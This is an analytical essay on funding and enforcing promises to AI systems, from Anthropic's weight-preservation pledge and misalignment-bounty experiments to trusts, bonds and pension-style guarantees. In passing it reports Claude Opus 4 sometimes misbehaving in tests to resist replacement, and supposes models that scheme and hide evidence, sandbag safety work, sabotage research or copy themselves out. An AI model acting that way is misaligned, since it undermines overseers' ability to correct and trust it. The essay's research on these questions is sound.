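Nobody has established that AI models want anything. Alexa Pan, who studies deals at Redwood Research, argues that this doesn't matter as long as a model changes its behaviour in response to an offer, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*. Experiments can test that without settling whether the model feels anything. Identifying the other party to a deal is harder. A model may accept an offer in one conversation while thousands of other conversations with the same model have no record of it. Stastny and his co-authors suggest training the model on documents about the deal, though they are unsure how well this would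 work.

Other objections apply to any bargaining with AI systems. A commenter on Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) worried that the rewards would go to whichever models were best at manipulating people. Transformer notes that rewarding evidence of past scheming could also backfire if a model learns to scheme and keep evidence of it.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

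Anthropic made the most definite promise so far in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025. It promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company." A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them.

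Both reasons for making promises to AI systems were behind this one. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 mostly used ethical means to argue against being replaced, but it sometimes misbehaved when the test left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less threatening if it does not delete them. It also describes the commitment as a precaution in case models have experiences that matter morally.

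The promise already covers retired models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists seven that were retired between January and August 2026, and the company still stated the commitment as of October. It did more for one of them, Claude Opus 3. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to the model, and that the company gave it a newsletter after it expressed interest in sharing its "musings and reflections". Keeping models available costs much more than storing their weights, and the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models, so Anthropic did not promise to do the same for others.

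Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, gives slightly different terms. In the version available in June 2026, Anthropic makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal order to delete the weights, and says it will look for a way to keep the weights safe if the company ceases to exist. This is a statement of intent, with no named custodian and no money set aside. Anthropic is even more cautious about the broader aim of treating AI systems with appropriate care, and writes that it "cannot promise this future to Claude."

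If Anthropic became insolvent, the weights would be among its most valuable assets, and its creditors would want to sell them. A buyer would have good reason to keep the newest models but might see no reason to store the old ones. The buyer would probably not have to honour Anthropic's promise, just as International Steel Group could buy Bethlehem's mills without taking on its pensions. A payment of 10 cents on the dollar would not help either, because a model cannot be partly preserved. The promise's wording also leaves unclear whether the company's "lifetime" would end if Anthropic merged into another company while solvent.

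Other developers appear to have promised less. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

### What researchers have paid so far

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus would object openly to tasks it disliked instead of misleading the experimenters. In some versions, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. When they offered a deal, Claude took it more than 75 percent of the time, according to Transformer. But offering money made no more difference than offering to take the objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work.

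The researchers paid the $4,000. Greenblatt's account, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Strange, Strange World of Alignment Training* (2025), lists $2,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group that Claude had proposed, and $1,500 for an animal charity fund.

In another experiment, *Making deals with AIs*, researchers offered models a bounty for reporting their own misalignment. In three of five samples, a model asked for the reward to go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The researchers donated in cryptocurrency so that anyone could check the transaction. A July 2025 update by Xodarap, a forum user involved in the programme, reports that only Gemini 2.5 Flash described itself as misaligned in that round. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash did not, and the researchers could not explain why its answer had changed. If a model's answers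 to much the same offer vary, they may not be evidence of its goals.

These payments show that people can keep small promises to AI systems. They provide little evidence about large promises due in 20 years, because the researchers paid soon after each experiment and nobody had to rely on a company's future finances.

### Three proposals for larger promises

Stastny and his co-authors propose a foundation with trustees who would represent the interests of AI systems. A developer that made a deal with an AI system would donate money to the foundation and earmark it for that system. The trustees would invest most of the money until society was stable and people had better tools to check whether the system had kept its side of the deal. They would then spend it as the system wished, if this was legal and did not endanger humanity. The system might choose a charity, for example, or computing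 time to run copies of itself.

The foundation would let the AI system rely more on the trustees than on the developer. The trustees could betray it too, and Redwood Research acknowledges that they would be hard to bind legally, because the law does not recognise an AI system as a person with rights to enforce. Redwood Research would therefore choose trustees who cared about the task, and look for a country whose law offered some remedy if they failed.

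Nardo describes a different scheme, which came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The developer signs separate contracts with several people the AI system trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay that person if the systems behave safely and would spend the money acceptably. The recommendation matters legally because a contract normally has to bind both sides.

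Each person then promises the AI system that they will spend the money as it asks. No court would enforce that second promise, so the scheme depends on choosing people who keep their word. Nardo lists 16 candidates and suggests adding others from more countries. If the developer refuses to pay, the people who signed can sue it under ordinary contract law.

Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would change the law instead. Nardo summarises their 2024 paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, as a proposal to give AI systems legal personhood and the right to sue. Salib points out that corporations can already own property and make contracts, although nobody thinks they are conscious. An AI system with those rights could make its own deal and hold its own money. Nardo doubts that legislatures will agree soon enough, and suspects that an AI system might not trust human courts to rule against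 humans.

| | Who owes the AI system | Who holds the money | Who can sue | When payment is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The developer until it donates, then the foundation | The foundation | The foundation, if the developer breaks a contract to donate; a remedy against the trustees is uncertain | Mostly after society is stable and someone has checked the system's conduct |
| Weil's scheme | The people who signed, by personal promise | The developer, then those people | Those people can sue the developer; nobody can sue them for the AI system | After the agreed term and checks, at a date the proposal leaves open |
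| Legal rights | The developer | The AI system, once paid | The AI system | Whenever the contract says |

### If the developer fails before it pays

Redwood Research and Nardo both discuss at length whether an AI system could trust people to keep their promises, but neither considers a developer that wants to pay and has no money. Nardo mentions that the legal system might collapse after a seizure of power or human extinction, but leaves out ordinary bankruptcy.

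The foundation offers the best protection against insolvency, although it was designed for another purpose. Once the developer has donated the money, it belongs to the foundation, and the developer's creditors normally have no claim on it, much as a company's lenders have no claim on its pension fund. They might still try to recover a large donation made shortly before the failure. Sears Canada's creditors sued over a dividend it had paid four years before it became insolvent. A court might also ask what the developer had received in return, since it already owned the system whose cooperation it was buying. If the developer only promised to donate later, the foundation would be an unsecured creditor.

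Under Weil's scheme, the developer keeps the money until the conditions are met. Having many people sign protects the AI system if one of them is dishonest, but it doesn't protect against bankruptcy, because all the contracts are with the same company. Suppose a developer owes ten people $1 million each, and unsecured creditors receive 10 cents on the dollar. The ten people would collect a total of $1 million instead of $10 million. They could get even less if the bankruptcy court has to value their claims before anyone has checked whether the AI system behaved safely. Once the money is paid, it belongs to the people who signed, so their own creditors or heirs could claim it.

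Legal rights would help an AI system that had already been paid. One still waiting for payment would have a valid claim on a company that could not pay it. Justice Stevens drew the same distinction between having a valid claim and being paid in the Nachman case. Without a special priority, the AI system's claim would be unsecured.

The behaviour that earns the reward could also make the developer less able to pay it. If a model proves that it has been sabotaging safety research, the developer may have to withdraw it from sale and delay the next one. The developer's income would then fall just after it came to owe the reward. The steelmakers' shutdown benefits fell due at an equally bad time.

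### How long promises compare with short ones

A developer's present finances are a poor guide to whether it can pay in 20 years, because even a small yearly risk of failure adds up over that time. The older American airlines had a combined pension surplus in 1999, but four of the largest had filed for bankruptcy by the end of 2005. Anthropic names competition and limited resources among the pressures on how it treats Claude.

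If a developer has a constant yearly chance q of failing, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − q)^n. An unfunded promise that pays nothing after a failure must therefore be 1 / (1 − q)^n times as large as a certain payment on the same date to have the same expected value. The table shows the promise needed to match a certain $100. The yearly risks are illustrations, not estimates for any company.

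| Yearly chance of failure | Due in 1 year | Due in 5 years | Due in 20 years | Due in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $101 | $105 | $122 | $149 |
| 3% | $103 | $116 | $184 | $338 |
| 5% | $105 | $129 | $279 | $778 |

The developer may also be dishonest. If there is a 50 percent chance that it intends to pay and a 54 percent chance that it survives for 20 years, the chance of payment is 27 percent. A bigger offer can make up for some of that, but Redwood Research warns that too large an offer may be harder to believe.

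This is a strong reason to start with deals that both sides can complete and check quickly. A developer could promise a donation if a model reveals a hidden flaw in some code, test whether the flaw is real and donate the same week. The developer would have little time to fail or change its mind, and the model would not need stable goals over many years. Each completed deal would also give later models some evidence that people pay. Stastny and his co-authors favour immediate payment where a model can demonstrate the improvement at once.

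Even in a short deal, a model has to believe that the offer is real, and developers routinely test models in invented situations. When a commenter pointed out that a developer could fake the contracts in Weil's scheme, Nardo agreed that this was a big problem and had no clever solution. Pan's colleague Lukas Finnveden and two co-authors have proposed that developers mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag and compensate models they deceive in safety tests, though this would be another promise for developers to keep.

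Some of the most valuable things a developer might want to buy from a model also take years to check. The developer can test a reported software flaw in an afternoon, but may not know for a decade whether a model held back its best ideas on safety. Paying early could also be dangerous if a misaligned system used the money to gain power. Another commenter on Nardo's post argued that nobody should pay until society can reliably detect AI systems that are causing catastrophic harm. Nardo agreed about large sums, but was happy to give $100 to a charity at Claude's request to set a precedent.

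A 2026 funding request, *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, proposes to test payments of about that size. The experimenter would offer models with known faults, such as cheating and hiding it, a $100 donation to a foundation of their choice for each fault they revealed. Because the experimenter would already know about some of the faults, the results could show whether the offer increased the number of true reports or just the total number.

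## Prefunding and guaranteeing long promises to AI systems

A developer that makes a 30-year promise to an AI system faces much the same problem Studebaker faced in 1950, but it has remedies that Studebaker lacked. Congress did not write pension law for AI systems, so applying those remedies to them requires inference. Researchers have published proposals on who should hold the money and who could sue for it. American nuclear regulators have dealt with many of the other questions, because a company that opens a reactor must pay to dismantle it decades later, when the company may no longer exist.

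### Defining the promise so that someone can price it

Anthropic has promised to store its models' weights for at least as long as the company exists. The promise may lapse if the company fails, which is when a fund would be most useful. Nobody can work out what the promise will cost, because it has no end date. CNH's retirees lost their health cover because their contract did not say how long the cover would last. To price a storage promise, an actuary would need to know its length, the number of copies, the security standard, how often someone must test that the files still load, and who may run the model.

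Suppose a company promises to keep one model's weights for 30 years, and that storage, testing and oversight cost $100,000 a year. That figure is only an illustration, and may be too high for simple storage, since Anthropic describes its commitment as low-cost. If the money earns 3 percent a year above inflation, the company needs to set aside

$100,000 × [1 − 1.03^−30] / 0.03 = about $1.96 million

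This assumes the cost rises only as fast as prices in general. The table shows what happens if it doesn't, with a first-year cost of $100,000 in every case.

| Yearly change in cost, after inflation | Sum needed now | How long $1.96 million would last |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 5% | $1.14 million | Indefinitely |
| No change | $1.96 million | 30 years |
| Rises 1% | $2.22 million | 25 years |
| Rises 2% | $2.54 million | 22 years |
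| Rises 5% | $3.90 million | 17 years |

A company could also fund a promise with no end date. If storage costs stayed constant, $3.33 million would pay for storage forever, only 70 percent more than the amount needed to fund 30 years.

A company can promise money more easily than a service. To pay $1 million in 20 years, adjusted for inflation, it needs about $554,000 today at the same 3 percent return, whatever storage or computing costs by then. If it promises a service, it bears the risk that the price will rise, as employers did when they promised retirees health care.

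Promising to run an old model is riskier than promising to store it, because running it requires chips, electricity and engineers for as long as anyone may use it. A developer could limit its risk by promising a fixed yearly budget for running the model. The model would then bear the risk of rising prices, as General Motors' retirees did once their health trust had only a fixed amount of money. If the cost of running the model rose 5 percent a year faster than the budget, after 20 years the budget would buy 38 percent of what it bought at first.

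### How the nuclear rules price a distant service

Dismantling a reactor is also a service due decades later, and US regulators make its owner keep updating the price. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a minimum sum for each power reactor. For the largest pressurised-water reactors, the most common American type, it is $105 million in January 1986 dollars, according to NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*. Each year the owner must multiply the minimum by at least

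0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B

where L, E and B show how many times the costs of labour, energy and waste burial have multiplied since 1986. If labour and energy cost twice as much and burial costs ten times as much, the factor is 3.76 and the minimum rises to $395 million. An owner that had used a general price index, and found that prices had doubled, would have aimed for $210 million and come up $185 million short. A developer could use a similar formula for stored models, with separate weights for storage, security and staff.

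The rule also limits the investment return that owners can assume when they calculate how much to set aside. The limit is generally 2 percent a year above inflation, unless the authority that sets their electricity rates allows more. At 2 percent, the storage promise would need $2.24 million instead of $1.96 million. Congress, by contrast, let airlines assume 8.85 percent before inflation.

### Funding the promise while the model is still earning

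Suppose the company sets nothing aside and pays the $100,000 each year out of revenue. If it has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 55 percent chance of surviving all 30 years. The promise is worth $1.96 million when discounted for interest alone. Also discounting each payment for the chance that the company has failed by then reduces the value to about $1.52 million.

Even that figure is too high if the purpose is to still have the weights after 30 years. It includes the value of 12 years of storage at a company that fails in year 13 and whose buyer deletes the files. If only the full 30 years count, the promise is worth 55 percent of $1.96 million, or about $1.07 million.

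A slow funding schedule does not help. Paying off $1.96 million in 30 equal annual instalments at 3 percent interest costs $100,000 a year, the same as the storage bill, so the fund never accumulates anything. Allis-Chalmers likewise followed the pension funding rules and left an almost empty fund.

A developer would do better to collect the money while customers are paying to use the model. If a model is on sale for three years, its developer could deposit about $634,000 at the end of each year and have the full $1.96 million when it retires the model. Retired models bring in little or no revenue, so the cost of storing them is a past-service liability that the company should fund at once. Funding storage for the seven models that Anthropic retired between January and August 2026 would take $13.7 million on the assumptions used here.

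The fund also has to be out of the company's reach. The NRC requires a reactor owner's fund to be separate from the owner's other assets and outside the owner's administrative control. The holder must be a government agency or an institution whose relevant operations a government agency examines. The NRC proposed general terms for these trusts to make sure the money would be available for its intended purpose (Federal Register, 2002).

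If a reactor's owner is not an electric utility, the rule bans the fund from investing in the securities of that owner or any other reactor owner. The General Motors health trust had no such protection, and at least 38 percent of its initial assets depended on GM. A trust for AI systems would probably need a broader ban covering other AI developers and their main suppliers, since a slump that bankrupted one developer would also hurt those companies. Young companies would dislike this ban because they often have more shares than cash to give.

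An owner may rely entirely on gradual deposits only if regulated electricity rates or an unavoidable customer charge will supply the money. Other owners can combine gradual deposits with a guarantee. An AI developer's customers can leave at any time, so by the same logic the developer should pay in advance or buy a guarantee for whatever it has not yet deposited.

Short deals can use a simpler kind of prefunding. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes an escrow held by software that both parties can inspect. In its example, a travel agency's AI agent books a trip and obtains a visa for a family. Once the agent proves that it has done both, the software releases €300 to the agency without further approval from the family. If the agent has not finished after 30 days, the family gets its money back.

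The family can't refuse to pay for finished work, because it has already put the money in escrow. But escrow requires either conditions precise enough for a program to check or an expert whose verdict both parties accept in advance. Judging whether a model held back its best safety ideas might mean keeping the escrow open for ten years, and the expert might never be sure.

### Deciding who comes first if the money runs short

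The South Bend plan's order of payment gave full pensions to older workers and about 15 percent to vested workers under 60. If a trust for AI systems has no order of payment, its trustees will have to choose one after the developer fails.

Unlike a pension, a stored model cannot be cut in proportion to a funding shortfall. Suppose a trust has promised to store ten models for 30 years and holds $11.8 million, which is 60 percent of what it needs. It could divide the money equally and store all ten for 14 years, after which the trustees may have to delete every one, or it could store six for the full 30 years and four not at all.

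Ranking types of benefit would make more sense than ranking models. Basic storage should come first for every model, perhaps offline and more cheaply than originally promised, because deletion is irreversible. Records of what each system did should come next. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* recommends that companies save model weights, and ideally the prompts and context, so people can later work out what compensation would be fair. Without those records, the trustees might not know what they owed. Money a system has already earned could come third, and the cost of running old models last.

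Recent promises should rank behind older ones. A developer close to bankruptcy might offer its models large rewards in return for cooperation, because it would not expect to pay them itself. United agreed to raise its mechanics' pensions by 45 percent in the year it went bankrupt. American and German pension insurers limit their cover for recent increases, and a trust could do the same for any promise the developer did not fully fund at the time.

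A legislature could also rank AI systems' claims against a failed developer ahead of its lenders' claims, as Canada will do for pension shortfalls from 2027. This priority would be hard to defend if it left less for unpaid workers or injured customers, and a well-funded trust would make it largely unnecessary.

### Naming someone who can sue

General Motors covered most union members' losses at Delphi but gave nothing to Delphi's salaried retirees, who had no union. An AI system is in an even weaker position because it cannot hire a lawyer or bring a case.

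Nardo and Weil propose that people the AI system trusts should hold enforceable contracts with the developer on its behalf. A commenter on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* pointed out that the law already has ways to represent parties that can't act for themselves, including companies and children. Nardo replied to another comment that he had come to think most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from any legal device.

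That may be true of a two-year deal, but someone who is 55 today will be 85 when a 30-year promise ends. A permanent office would be safer, with rules for choosing successors and a budget from the trust. Its holder should not work for the developer or own shares in it.

The officeholder should also not be allowed to trade one model's claims for another's. United's pilots' union made such a trade when it gave up the pension plan in exchange for notes that went only to active pilots. Someone who represented all of a developer's models might give up the storage of old models to win better terms for new ones, particularly if the new ones were doing useful work and the developer wanted their cooperation.

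No one can enforce a promise without knowing how well it is funded. Members of Bethlehem Steel's pension plan received no notices of underfunding in the years just before it ended. Reactor owners must report to the NRC at least every two years on how much they need for decommissioning, how much they have saved and still have to collect, and what they assume about costs and returns. They must report annually if the reactor is within five years of closing or if they are involved in a merger or acquisition. Congress's pension auditors found that official figures could hide a large shortfall, so a trust for AI systems should also publish what its assets would cover if the developer failed that day.

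### Whether a PBGC for AI promises could work

The PBGC insures more than 20,000 single-employer plans, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. Suppose ten developers form an insurance pool, and each has $20 million of unfunded promises and a 2 percent chance of failing each year. The pool's expected loss is $4 million a year, so each developer would pay a premium of $400,000. A single failure would use up five years of the pool's premiums, and there is a 64 percent chance of at least one failure in the first five years.

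That calculation assumes the failures are independent, but all ten companies might depend on the same investors, chip suppliers and demand for AI. If a slump bankrupted five of them at once, the pool would owe $100 million. The other five would each have to pay up to $20 million, as much as they had promised their own models, when they were probably short of money too.

A guarantor of promises to AI systems would have no record of past losses to use in setting its premium. Congress had a study of earlier pension failures when it chose the PBGC's first premium, and still set it too low.

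The developer would also control much of what the insurer covered. A steelmaker could raise its workers' pensions shortly before it failed, but it could not quickly add thousands of pensioners. A developer can release or copy models cheaply, so a guarantee of a fixed amount per model would give it a reason to claim for as many as possible. The developer would often also judge whether a model had earned its reward. If it were about to go bankrupt, it would lose little by approving every claim, so the insurer would have to check each model's conduct itself.

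An insurer could reduce these problems by covering only basic storage, capping its payments to each company and requiring developers to fund nearly all the cost in advance. Such a scheme might survive, but it would add little to what the developers' own trusts provided.

The nuclear rules require each power reactor owner to have its own fund, bond or other assurance, rather than relying on a common pool. The NRC counts 195 organisations covered by its reactor licensing regulations, far more than there are leading AI developers.

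### Mutual cover, bonds and full prefunding

Developers could insure one another without building up a fund, and divide each loss among the remaining developers, as German employers do. They wouldn't have to guess the right premium in advance. But Germany spreads its losses across the whole economy, while a group of AI developers would be closer to the American coal companies that had to pay for their failed rivals' retirees.

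A surety bond is more promising. For a fee, a bank or insurer agrees to pay if the developer does not. On the earlier assumptions, the fee for a bond covering the rest of the 30 years of storage would be about $29,000 a year while the company survived, before the issuer's costs and profit.

The issuer might cancel the bond when the developer gets into difficulty. The NRC has a good rule that protects against this. A bond with a fixed term must renew automatically unless the issuer gives at least 90 days' notice. If the reactor owner then fails to provide an acceptable replacement within 30 days, the issuer must pay the full amount into the decommissioning trust before the bond expires. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the owner has defaulted.

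However, an issuer that cannot cancel the bond will want security, and it may ask a young company to deposit most of the money at the start. The bond would then cost nearly as much as full prefunding.

| Arrangement for the storage promise | Cost to the developer | If the developer fails after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment, no cover | $100,000 a year | Storage may stop |
| Mutual cover | $100,000 a year plus a share of other developers' losses | Surviving developers pay, if they can |
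| Bond | About $129,000 a year plus the issuer's costs and profit | The issuer pays about $1.49 million into a trust |
| Full prefunding | $1.96 million at the start | The trust continues to pay |

A parent company's guarantee is cheaper, and the NRC accepts one if the parent passes a financial test. It could suit a developer owned by a much larger technology company, but it would be worth little if the whole corporate group failed, as Nortel did.

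Full prefunding looks like the best choice for storage, because the sum is small and deletion is permanent. It is much less practical for the very large rewards that some researchers have in mind. A developer that had to lock up a billion dollars for 20 years might prefer not to make the deal. A bond for part of the sum, or a series of small deals that the developer could pay immediately, would be more realistic.

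### What pensioners can do that AI systems cannot

Congress provided much of the money that rescued failing pension plans, and the people in those plans could vote. Pensioners have also sued in their own names, and even when they lost, as Delphi's salaried retirees did, they could lobby Congress. An AI system can do none of these things, so if the original arrangement fails, it should expect less help than pensioners have had.

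A retiree also knows whether this month's payment has arrived, but a stored model is not running and cannot notice if someone deletes it. Even a running model may be unable to check what people tell it about a trust. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that no law prevents people from defrauding AI systems, and that developers have in one way or another selected all the information their models see.

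A trust can therefore protect a promise from the developer's creditors without convincing the AI system that the promise is real. That protection is still worth having if the aim is to treat the system well, but the trust does little to make the system behave more safely unless the system believes in it.

Redwood Research proposes that a company choose a phrase and never lie to its models when that phrase is present. The company would normally remove the phrase from customers' messages, so that outsiders could not misuse it, and would keep it out of experiments that involve deception. This takes little effort to try, but it still relies on the company's honesty, and a model would have to know that the company had kept to the rule.

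Nardo thinks a model that can browse the internet and use video can check more easily, since a fake video call with a trusted person is harder to produce than a fake email. He accepts that such a model would also be harder to monitor. A public trust with audited accounts might help without giving the model more freedom. News reports, tax filings and court records would mention the trust for years, and later models would see them in training. A developer could still filter or fake this material, but that would probably cost more than setting up a real fund to store a few models.

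AI systems have an advantage over pensioners in that a model's weights can be stored until there is money to run it. Some of Nortel's retirees died before they received their share of the company's assets. If a trust can pay for basic storage but not for running a model, it can invest the rest of its money and try again later. At a return of 3 percent a year above inflation, $1 million grows to about $2.4 million in today's money after 30 years.

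### Money set aside for a mistaken promise

The strongest reason not to set money aside irrevocably is that the promise itself may be a mistake. Fortune reported that Anthropic does not know whether Claude has any moral status. If Claude has none, money for its welfare does it no good and could have paid for safety research or medicine.

Even if models have interests, a developer may misjudge them. When Anthropic tried out its retirement interviews on Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's responses were mostly neutral about being retired. They included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. One interview is weak evidence of a model's preferences, but this one gives no reason to think that Sonnet 3.6 would have chosen 30 years of storage.

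Keeping the weights could also be dangerous. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines that Anthropic discovers that a model it has released is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Thieves might steal the weights, or the model might copy itself elsewhere, so Anthropic might have to delete the weights despite its promise. Haggstrom concludes that if such a scenario is plausible enough, Anthropic should not have made the promise. A reader suggested instead keeping the weights offline in a maximum-security facility, perhaps with a date for permanent deletion.

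A promise with an exception for dangerous models seems better than no promise, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude already allows for extreme cases. But if the developer alone decides which models are dangerous, it can use the exception to escape a promise that has become inconvenient. A court, a regulator or an independent panel should have to agree that a model is dangerous before the exception applies.

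Making the money itself flexible is harder. A trust protects money from a company's creditors because the company can't take it back, even for good reasons. The trust's terms could name a second purpose, such as research on AI welfare or an ordinary charity, and let independent trustees switch to it at a review every ten years. The money should not return to the developer. Pacific Lumber's owner kept more than $50 million of pension surplus after moving the company's retirees to a weak insurer, and a developer that could recover its deposit would have a similar incentive to decide that its models had no interests.

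A developer could also start by funding only ten years of storage, which needs about $853,000 instead of $1.96 million. If the developer added about $74,400 at the end of each year, the trust could pay that year's storage bill and still have ten years in reserve. The developer would have much less money tied up and could stop contributing if the promise proved mistaken. If the developer failed, the trust could pay to store the weights for ten years, but after that someone else would have to agree to pay.
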